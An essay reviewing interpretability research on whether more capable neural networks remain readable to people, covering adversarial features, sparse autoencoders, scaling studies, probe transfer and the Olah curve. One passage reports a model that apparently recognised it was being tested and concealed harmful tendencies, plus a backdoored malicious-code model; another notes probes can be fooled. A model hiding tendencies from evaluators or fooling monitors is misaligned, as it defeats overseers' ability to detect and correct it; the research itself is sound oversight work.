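They also reported that the method resisted attacks about as well as the best existing defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that it did not when they trained the networks with the public code and attacked them more carefully. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% with the original test to 11% with theirs on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The original attack had done badly because the random changes and the rule for combining layers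 made it hard to work out which way to alter the picture. Only some of the alterations that Zhang and colleagues found were readable.

The size of the changes helps reconcile the two papers. The pear and the elephant changed by up to half of the full brightness range, whereas the robustness tests allowed about 3%. So large changes that make the network classify a picture as something else can also change what people see in it, but small changes that people can't read still fool the network.

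This weakens a conclusion in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which takes the original result as a sign that human-like visual concepts depend on architecture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hardly changed the architecture, using standard networks with a wider first layer and a new last layer. They also found that ordinary classifiers, without multi-resolution training, yield recognisable pictures if the attacker builds the changes from patterns at many resolutions. Ordinary networks therefore seem to have both readable and unreadable features, and the search method affects which ones a researcher finds.

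Designers can still influence which features a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a set of training images to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust classifier. But ordinary training on ordinary data does not favor features that people can see, because it rewards features only for being useful. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks will be both robust and interpretable only if designers build human preferences into training. On this evidence, a successor's readability will depend partly on whether its designers do this, and not just on how capable it is.

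### The same behaviour with different internals

Networks can also behave identically without being alike inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture also shows how the skull takes shape layer by layer.

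One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Kumar and colleagues gave the other network the same architecture but new random weights, then trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to copy the first one's output.

The Picbreeder network shows left–right symmetry from its early layers, and has separate neurons for the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, most neurons show irregular patches, and this symmetry appears only at the output. Changing its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

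The difference resembles that between two ways of programming a symmetrical picture:

unified: colour(x, y) = g(|x|, y)
fractured: colour(x, y) = g₁(x, y) on the left, and g₂(x, y) on the right

In the unified version, a reader who understands how g draws one eye understands both, but in the fractured version the reader has to work out each eye separately and can't tell from the program that they are meant to match. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", which split one concept into several pieces and mix those pieces with unrelated ones.

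A rotation of the activations might reveal hidden order, as it does for the recipe and French neurons in the earlier example. Kumar and colleagues tested this by drawing the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and by changing the weights in random directions, but the copy still looked disorganised.

The comparison is not entirely fair. People chose the Picbreeder images at every generation, and people like symmetry, so human taste helped produce the readable network. The copy was trained on only one skull, so its training did little to favor treating symmetry as a rule. Kumar and colleagues themselves ask whether a network trained on trillions of skulls would learn that rule.

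Their evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong all three times when it was about chickens, ducks and geese. This could mean that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but, as the skull shows, we can't tell from correct answers whether a model has one procedure or many.

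The study did not compare two trained copies with each other, so it does not show that ordinary networks fail to converge. They might all converge on the same kind of disorder. That would be worse for the hopeful argument than no convergence, because researchers could then expect the disorder to reappear in successors.

A change to training may make a network's neurons more regular. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalise the first when its activations are hard to compress. With this penalty, a network that drew a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons and almost the same output. A small transformer that learned division modulo 97 needed, in the median case, about 12 times fewer steps before it could solve new problems. Regularity seems to help people read the butterfly network, but people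 need not recognise every regular pattern.

### How stitching can succeed between dissimilar networks

Bansal and colleagues' stitching experiments seemed to show that one network can use another's representations through a simple connecting layer. Later studies found that stitching can succeed even when the representations are quite different.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a connecting layer to feed the output of a late layer in one small residual network into a much earlier point in another, and still got high accuracy. The late layer's output should be close to a finished answer, whereas the layers receiving it normally process something much rawer. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the connecting layer finds a different representation that leads to the same output, rather than recreating the one those layers normally receive.

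For example, suppose the receiving layers classify an image as a cat or a dog based only on whether 2a − b is positive, where a and b are two activations. In the network those layers come from, photographs of cats produce vectors near (3, 1), so 2a − b is about 5. A connecting layer could instead send (0, −5), which also gives 5, although no real photograph has produced a vector like that in the original network. The stitched network would still classify the cat correctly, even though the two representations would have only the resulting answer in common.

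*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that connecting layers trained for accuracy can produce vectors far outside the receiving network's normal range, and that the resulting scores can fail the basic test of identifying the matching layers of two networks with the same architecture. The paper recommends training the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations. Stitching still has some value, because *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that the error after stitching has an upper bound that depends on how well the representations align. Similar representations should therefore stitch well, but a good stitch does not establish that two representations are similar, still less that a label a person gave to a feature in one network applies in the other.

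### Concepts that machines have and people lack

Been Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, draws people's concepts as a circle H and a machine's as a circle M. The circles overlap, but each contains concepts that the other lacks. When two machines converge, the overlap between their circles, M₁ and M₂, grows. People can read only the part of that overlap that also lies in H, and this part can stay the same size while M₁ and M₂ grow more alike. The invisible patterns in photographs, for example, lie in both M₁ and M₂ but outside H.

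Kim thinks researchers went wrong by assuming that M and H were the same. They made maps to highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision, because people can see pixels. In 2018, she and her colleagues found that the maps looked virtually the same after they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. They later proved that a common family of these methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how a prediction depends on a feature. The maps looked like explanations because people could recognise the objects in them.

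The circle H can change. Kim compares machine concepts to *jeong*, a Korean word for a bond that is less than love but more than liking, and that never forms suddenly. A foreigner can learn the word but first needs to hear a lot about Korean culture.

Something similar happened with a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that researchers looked for the state of each square with linear probes, using the labels "empty", "black" and "white". These probes did badly, although more complex ones worked. Neel Nanda and his colleagues then found that the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and simple probes succeeded with those labels. Some features that seem unreadable today may also be readable if researchers look for the right concept.

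A near match between a model's concept and the human one could cause more trouble than an obvious gap, because people may not notice the difference. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this worry to the concept of goodness. A model's version might agree with the human one in very many cases and diverge only when the model relies on it heavily or something optimises strongly against it. A person who checked the feature for goodness on ordinary examples would name it correctly but still be wrong about what the model would do in those cases.

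### How researchers select readable features

If researchers mostly report the shared features they recognise, published examples make shared features look more readable than they are. Researchers can do this in good faith, because a feature that responds to DNA makes a better illustration than one nobody can describe.

A matching method can have the same effect if it filters the pairs. Lan and colleagues, for example, kept only pairs that shared a keyword. Suppose two models share 1,000 features, of which people can name 400. If a filter keeps 90% of the nameable features and 10% of the others, 360 nameable and 60 unnameable features remain. A researcher would then conclude that 86% of the shared features are readable, when the true figure is 40%.

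Explanation methods can also select which features people see. Many favour smooth or familiar-looking images, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that this hides features the network uses. Sometimes the selection is deliberate. In Kim's work on chess, the team discarded 96% of candidate concepts before showing any to people.

Scoring a random sample blind, as Bricken and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. But they studied the features of only one dictionary, and autoencoders introduce their own selection bias.

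### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly, and the part it misses has no dictionary entries that people could try to name. Even Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary missed 5.5% of the layer's contribution to predicting text.

An average like this can hide failures on rare behaviours. Suppose that deleting the layer raises the model's loss by an average of 1 unit per token. Suppose also that the layer supports a behaviour that matters for only one token in 10,000, and that removing this behaviour raises the loss on that token by 10 units. A dictionary that missed the behaviour completely would raise the average loss by only 0.001 units, or 0.1% of the layer's contribution. The missing 5.5% could therefore consist of 55 such behaviours.

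Some of what an autoencoder misses may be impossible to describe well as a sum of directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that networks do not represent every feature as a single direction. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder might describe the circle with seven easily named features, one for each day, but a reader could still miss that the model can count forward from Friday by moving around the circle.

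Fracture would still make a model hard to read after superposition had been undone. If a model has five partial versions of addition, a perfect dictionary would list at least five features, and the reader would have to discover that they do the same job. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition probably results from fractured and entangled circuitry. This is speculative, as the toy models of superposition show that it can also arise simply because a network has more features than neurons.

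The remainder matters for convergence too, because mutual kNN, CKA and vec2vec all use whole activation vectors. Two networks could score as similar partly because of something no dictionary has captured.

### Can people name the shared features of language models?

Someone who expects stronger models to be readable can reply that the best counterexample comes from images, whereas most of the shared features found in language models have clear names. The universal neurons in GPT-2 usually did, and the features that reappeared across dictionaries were less often about fragments of spelling. There is also reason to expect text to be easier, because an attacker can't change a word by 2%, as they can a pixel, so text contains no invisible patterns of that kind. This is a good reply, but how much it supports depends on the grade of readability.

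A probe can detect what it was trained to detect on ordinary inputs and still rely on the same unreadable patterns as the network it examines. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered photographs to fool a probe on one layer, its accuracy fell to zero, while probes on distant layers were much less affected. Their defence, which included combining layers, still fell to 11% accuracy under a stronger attack. They tested image classifiers, but they note that language models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A probe that has worked on ordinary text may therefore fail if someone wants to fool it or if training rewards fooling it.

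The reply is most convincing about naming features. People can name many of the features that language models share, often the more important ones. But the universal neurons were at most 5% of the total. Also, a name that fits a feature's usual examples may not fit how it responds to unusual inputs.

The reply helps least with accounting, because a collection of nameable parts can still be hard to understand. People can read the Othello model's internal board, but later work that Kumar and colleagues cite found that the model updates it with many local rules. One applies when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Anthropic's Claude likewise added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for numbers of about that size. Each rule makes sense by itself, but to predict what the Othello model will do in a new position, a person would need to know all the rules that could apply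 and how the model combines them when they conflict.

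## How readability has changed as models have grown stronger

People can name many of the features that today's networks share. If the hopeful argument is right, this will remain true as networks get stronger, and researchers can check this on several generations of existing models. A fair comparison is hard to design, because a test can make one model look more readable than another for reasons unrelated to how well people understand it.

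### Single units in image classifiers

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million labelled photographs, but two were trained on 400 million images from the web. They tested whether people could work out what activated 84 randomly chosen units in each model.

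A participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The team collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and kept the 76,000 that passed its quality checks.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the unit came from. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the score, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The models' accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relation to how well people understood their units. Models that made decisions more like people's were no more readable.

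Another version replaced the photographs with computer-generated images designed to activate the unit. These helped participants less than photographs did for every model, and the more accurate models tended to score lower. But a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks scored much higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that designers can make features more readable by changing how they train a model.

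Even the 80% accuracy was partly due to an easy test, because the two new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When the team used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not to predict its response to images in general.

The test also had a flaw that made comparisons between models unreliable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* points out that people can sometimes pick the right image by working out what a unit does not respond to. The paper measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In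 the original study, ResNet-50 had seemed more readable, with 83% against the transformer's 80%. But ResNet-50's score was only 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's was about 26 points above, so their order reversed.

The correction affects the small differences between models more than the finding that readability did not improve much. A bigger limitation is that the study examined single units, which superposition makes hard to read. If larger models had clearer features but still spread them over many units, this test could miss the improvement.

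### Single neurons in language models

In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar test on language models, with AI systems in place of the participants. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they had GPT-4 write a short explanation of a neuron from text that activated it. A second model used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.

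According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the research, explanation scores "plummet" as the explained model gets larger. But a low score can result from a poor explanation as well as from a neuron that is hard to explain. In a summary with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that more capable models wrote better explanations, but that GPT-4's were still worse than people's. A person might therefore have found meanings in some of the neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain.

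Neurons may also have been the wrong thing to explain. In one layer, the average neuron scored only 0.147. Bau Lab reports that when the team searched for directions that could be explained well, the ones it found averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. The search selected directions for their high scores, so 0.718 does not describe a typical feature. But the result shows that a layer can contain readable directions even if most of its neurons look meaningless.

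*Sparse Transformer* (2026) more recently found that neurons became more readable when only a model's width increased, the opposite of the earlier trend. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons per model, then used them to tell text that activated a neuron from text that did not. Three ordinary models of increasing width scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667, where guessing would score 0.5. A wider layer has more room for the same features, so fewer of them need to share a neuron. A model that is larger in every respect may also have more features to store, which could explain why the earlier study found a decline.

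### Features instead of neurons

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* avoids the problem of mixed neurons by testing features from sparse autoencoders. Two of its six vision transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, which learned from photographs labeled by people. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks.

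The team chose 559 varied photographs and, for each one, took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. They showed people examples of what activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph, while others wrote a short description of the feature. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

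Clicks need careful scoring, because some features are active in one small spot and others across half the picture. Let p be the share of pixels with less activity than the one a person clicked, and let m be the share with less than the average activity. The score is

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) if p is at least m
0.5 · p/m if p is below m

so a click on a pixel of average activity always scores 0.5. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel more active than 95% of the others. If the feature is concentrated in a small area and m is 0.9, the click scores 0.75. If the feature is spread out and m is 0.5, it scores 0.95. The rule is therefore strict with concentrated features, which is worth remembering because models with such features did best.

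The table multiplies the click scores by 100. The agreement column shows how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
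| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were less readable than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement, so an overseer who relied on a feeling of understanding would have trusted the wrong model.

Six models are too few to establish the team's conclusion that readability is unrelated to ability, because with so few, only a very strong correlation could have reached statistical significance. All six correlations between the readability measures and performance at classifying or segmenting images were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. On a third task, telling which parts of an image belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero. These results are consistent with no relationship,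 but also with readability falling as models improve.

Two other properties predicted readability better. Models with more concentrated features scored higher on every measure, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. Models were also more readable the more closely they matched people's judgments of broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Matching people's judgments of fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, made no clear difference. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages concentrated features, which may be why it was easier to read than DINOv2.

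The gap between supervised and foundation models could have more to do with human labels than with ability. ViT-B learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, and the team examined the layer just before its final answer, where features are likely to be close to those categories. Foundation models didn't have to learn such categories. The team suggests that they may have developed "superhuman" features that are useful but hard for people to understand. The study doesn't test this, but either explanation would weaken the hopeful argument, because a more capable model can lose some of the readability that human labels gave its predecessor.

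### Similarity to human readers and brains

A network that processes information as people do might be easier for people to understand, so some researchers look at how human-like models are. One test uses reading times. People tend to slow down at unexpected words, and a language model's surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave the word)

Oh and Schuler (2023) found that surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds each word, predicts human reading times less well when it comes from larger language models, even though these models are better at predicting text. A plausible reason is that a large model has learned from far more text than any person could read. For example, it might give a rare surname a probability of 1/8, which is a surprisal of 3 bits, while readers find the name as surprising as a word with a probability of 1/1,024,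 or 10 bits. The model's surprisal would then be too low to explain why readers slow down at the name.

Results from brain recordings are less consistent. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with functional MRI recordings. Most of the studies fitted a linear map from activations to brain responses, as Raugel and colleagues did for images. If larger models are converging on a representation of the world that brains share, they should predict brain responses better than smaller models do.

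Three teams found that larger models did better. One of them, Antonello and colleagues, found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount. But Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, already came close to the highest score, and further improvement in predicting text did not help.

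Lin and colleagues suspected that larger models do better partly because their vectors are longer, which gives the linear map more numbers to work with. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length. Suppose training raises a small model's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a large model's from 0.17 to 0.25. The large model scores higher, but training added only 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the small one. In the actual study, correcting for the untrained models' scores reduced the advantage of larger models or even reversed it.

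López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the idea that larger, more capable models are more brain-like, though size does not explain everything. That conclusion seems too favourable, because one of the studies found that the trend levels off and another found that it could disappear after a basic correction. The evidence on other kinds of training is also mixed. Training models to follow varied instructions improved brain alignment by 6% on average in a study of 25 models, but another study found no significant benefit among models of the same size.

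Which features models share with people may matter more than a single score. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used features from Gemma-2-2B to predict the brain responses of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. Their autoencoder arranged its features in five nested sets, from the most general to the most detailed. About 18 features per brain location predicted responses nearly as well as the model's full activations. The general features predicted best, and many of the selected features had simple descriptions, such as scenery, emotions or questions.

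This is encouraging for general features, which Gerasimov and colleagues also found more likely to reappear in other dictionaries. But it gives little evidence about the detailed features that a stronger model might add. These experiments also measure whether activations predict human responses, and activations can do that even if nobody can interpret them. Human-like decisions did not make the image models' units more readable either.

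### Features that several languages share

The most hopeful observations come from language models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a larger model shares more of its features between languages than a smaller one. If a feature for "opposite" works in English, French and Chinese, a researcher can name it once and use that name in all three. The sharing also suggests that the feature represents a meaning rather than a particular word. As models improve, they may therefore replace many narrow features with fewer general ones, which would make the models easier to read.

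However, the comparison covers only concepts that people already express in several languages, so it does not show whether the larger model also gained features that have no name in any language.

### Thoughts a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a method for finding words that a model could produce but has not necessarily written. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would affect the model's later output. For a layer l, it computes

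J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

where h_l,t is the activation vector at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of text, so that it reflects what an activation makes the model likely to say in general, and not just in one context. To interpret a new activation vector h, the researchers compute

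word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_l h))

Here W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into a score for each token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

For example, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five in its answer, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised what a protein does from its sequence.

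The method also gave readable signs of misbehaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes revealed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This shows that the representations affected what the model did, which is stronger evidence than a plausible word list.

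The team defines the J-space as the set of activations that combine a small number of these word directions. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many separate processes. They argue that a language model might develop something similar because intermediate results are more useful if many parts of the model can read them in the same format.

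If so, stronger models might also need such a format, and their most complex reasoning would remain partly readable. The features that matter most for deliberate reasoning would be the easiest to put into words. This is one of the better arguments for optimism about stronger models because it ties readability to an ability people want those models to have.

But this is not a full account of the model. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the lens gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers. In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. More generally, it always returns words from the model's vocabulary. If a stronger model had a concept with no human name, the lens would still rank familiar words, and a reader might mistake the nearest one for a translation.

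The readable format could also result from training on human text, since the directions are defined by the words a model might produce. If so, it should be less useful in a successor that does much of its learning without language. Establishing a trend would require applying the method in the same way to models of several sizes, not just to one strong model.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability had declined, but this finding is about the reasoning a model writes out. That reasoning can become less informative even if the model's activations stay as readable as before.

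### Models built to be readable

Designers can deliberately make a model's neurons more readable. *Sparse Transformer* describes a language model that limits how many neurons are active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866 on the test described earlier, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from the limit and not from having more neurons. Two models can therefore predict text equally well but differ greatly in how readable their neurons are, at least according to an AI judge.

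In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs tested whether such readability survives as models grow, using models the company had developed. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, using an automated system to label millions of documents. They then trained the models to recognise these concepts and predict text at the same time.

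Each model has an extra module just before its output, which splits the activation vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a sum of directions for named concepts, u is a sum of directions that the model learned without names, and e is whatever remains. The score for a possible next token y is the sum of what each part contributes to it:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + e · W_y

where W_y is the output direction for that token. A user can therefore see how much each named concept contributed to a particular word, without having to train a separate autoencoder afterwards.

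The team trained models with and without this module across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module had a small effect on the rate at which models improved, and that effect did not grow with scale. The final model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

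Four measures of readability also improved with scale. The team used the smaller models to predict the 8-billion-parameter model's results, first from computing power alone and then from model size and the amount of text.

| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and text | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recognising concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
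| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share of output from k and u, not e | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their words, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Most of the predictions were close. But one of the two predictions for overlap was too high and the other too low, so small models were a poor basis for predicting whether the named and unnamed parts would stay separate.

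The measures are also weaker evidence of readability than their names suggest. The share of output from k and u counts unnamed concepts (u) as well as named ones (k), and the model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Suppose that for some word the named concepts contribute 2, the unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1. The share would be 89%, but named concepts would account for only 22%. A stronger model could therefore improve this score by relying more on unnamed concepts.

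The low recognition error is hard to interpret too, because most of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If each passage contained ten of them and all were equally common, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of ten in 33,000 would have an error of about 0.003. The improvement with scale is more informative than the absolute error, but it partly reflects a handicap of the smallest models. The concept module took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.

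Matching concepts to their words is closer to naming, and the team did not train the models for it directly. An AI judge compared each concept's label with the words that concept made most likely, and larger models trained on more text generally did better. This is evidence that designers can keep a chosen set of human concepts readable as models grow, at least up to 8 billion parameters. It does not show that people could read anything else a stronger model learns, because the set is fixed and anything new would go into the unnamed part or the remainder.

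The unnamed parts are also difficult to remove. Dropping the remainder forced everything through k and u but made the model noticeably less capable, so the team kept the remainder.

### Moving tools from small models to large ones

Researchers would not need to start again with each successor if what they learned from a small model also worked on a larger one, but they should check that it does. The Steerling-8B team tested many of its training choices on models with 1 billion parameters, yet some problems appeared only in the full run. In the final third of that run, the model's named and unnamed parts began to overlap much more. The team attributes this to training changes that had seemed harmless at the smaller scale.

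Changing the model's behaviour through its named concepts also proved unreliable. The researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and had an AI judge score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for its quality. They compared this with describing the concept in the prompt.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 |
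| Description in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Added direction | 1.072 | 0.972 |

Adding the direction made the concept more noticeable but the text much worse. The method also failed to generalise to rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the team intervened. So even in a model with labelled directions, a correct label did not guarantee useful control. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such interventions during training, and they added some in a later stage.

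A more direct test is to take a tool from one model and use it in another. The simplest approach is to run the same unlabelled prompts through a small model and a large one, then fit a matrix N that turns the large model's vectors into approximations of the small model's. If a probe in the small model computes w · x, the same probe can be applied to a vector z in the large model as

w · (Nz) = (Nᵀw) · z

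so Nᵀw is a ready-made probe for the large model. To transfer a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, they would need a matrix M that maps in the other direction, and would add Mv to the large model in place of v.

Armstrong and colleagues' read-outs for correctness and sentiment carried over between language models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. This is direct evidence that detection can work across large differences in model size, but not that steering vectors or whole dictionaries of features carry over too. The Steerling results suggest that finding a concept's direction is easier than using it to control a model.

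Transfer by a matrix also has a built-in limit. Suppose the small model's vectors have two numbers, the large model's have three, and

N = [1 0 0; 0 0.5 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A probe w = (1, 2) in the small model becomes (1, 1, 0) in the large one. Whatever probe we start with, the third number will always be 0, so no transferred probe can detect a feature that the large model represents only there. The same applies to real models. If the small model's vectors have 2,000 dimensions and the large model's have 8,000, all the probes one can transfer in this way lie in a space of at most 2,000 dimensions.

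The old probes could therefore keep working in a successor while missing its new features. Researchers can check a transferred sentiment probe by running labelled reviews through the larger model. But they cannot use examples from the small model to build a probe for a behaviour that only the larger model is capable of.

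## Representations in systems that surpass people

Most of the features described so far come from models doing things people can also do, such as recognising animals or continuing a sentence, so researchers could compare those features with concepts they already had. A later model that outperforms people may also use concepts nobody has thought of. To prepare for that case, researchers can ask what makes a concept useful to any capable system, and they can study systems that already beat people at one narrow task, such as chess.

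### The Olah curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described a curve that Olah uses to show how he expects readability to change as models get stronger. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah wrote in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

| Strength of the model | Readability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | High | The model has few parts, and each has an obvious meaning |
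| Stronger, but well below people | Low | The model lacks the capacity for the concepts it needs, so it uses confused ones |
| Near human level | High | The model has room for clear concepts, which resemble people's |
| Beyond human level | Falling | The concepts are still clear, but increasingly alien |

Linear regression is an example of the first stage. If a model predicts a flat's price as 50,000 plus 2,000 for every square metre, the 2,000 is easy to interpret. In the second stage, an image classifier might have room for only one feature to separate dogs from everything else. It might learn "furry with a dark nose", which also fits bears and some cats. A larger classifier could combine features for snouts, ears and body shape into a feature much closer to what people mean by a dog.

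Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability was that better image models had clearer concepts, with InceptionV1, for example, being more interpretable than the older AlexNet. This evidence covers only a short part of the curve. Zimmermann and colleagues tested models with human participants, starting with GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), and found that the units of newer, more accurate models were no easier to understand.

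Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, also doubted this evidence in a review posted under Hubinger's article. He argued that even when a classifier seems to have a human concept, it is hard to be confident that it does without knowing how the network builds that concept. When researchers search widely for the image that most activates a neuron, they often find something bizarre. Filan added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find inside the system that has it. People easily understand one another's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists cannot recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain.

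The curve also doesn't specify what "readability" measures. Suppose people can name 40 of a small model's 100 features and 600 of a larger model's 1,000. The share they can name rises from 40% to 60%, but the number they can't name rises from 60 to 400. The larger model is therefore easier to understand in general, but ruling out a hidden danger in it may be harder.

Olah pictured the final fall as gradual, with models becoming harder to read before they became impossible to read. Asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would lie on the curve, he said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand these with effort, and expected later abstractions to be very useful to anyone who mastered them but to "take more and more effort to understand". He had already learned things about dog breeds from the features of ordinary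 image classifiers.

Hubinger concluded that interpretability should remain useful up to and including human-level general AI, though perhaps not far beyond. He also suggested that the fall in interpretability might disappear if the reader were an "amplified overseer", a person assisted by AI systems. This is possible, but the person would have to trust the assistants' explanations, and assistants strong enough to understand the alien concepts might be hard to read themselves.

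### More than one scale

The curve represents a whole model as one point, as if all its concepts improved together. A critic questioned this assumption in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose view is similar to Olah's. The critic argued that if concepts lay on a single scale from worse to better, an image classifier with poor concepts should have much the same ones as a small child. If the two had different concepts, a model might become much stronger without ever having the same concepts as people. The critic's evidence was mixed. Classifiers' mistakes on difficult photographs did not look very human, but some, such as mistaking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion, were not totally inhuman.

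A model could also be at several stages at once. If a third of its concepts were cruder than people's, a third about the same and a third more advanced, its concepts would be at human level on average, where the curve predicts high readability. But people would struggle to follow any reasoning that combined all three kinds.

Shah replied that the classifiers' simpler features, such as edges, curves and colours, are readable. He thought their strange higher-level concepts were bad ones that work only because sorting photographs into fixed classes is a narrow task. A system with broader abilities would, in his view, need better concepts, and these should be more like ours. This is a reasonable explanation of the classifiers' odd mistakes, but it fits less well with the later finding that image models trained for many uses had less readable features than a supervised model of the same size.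 That finding suggests that training may affect readability separately from ability.

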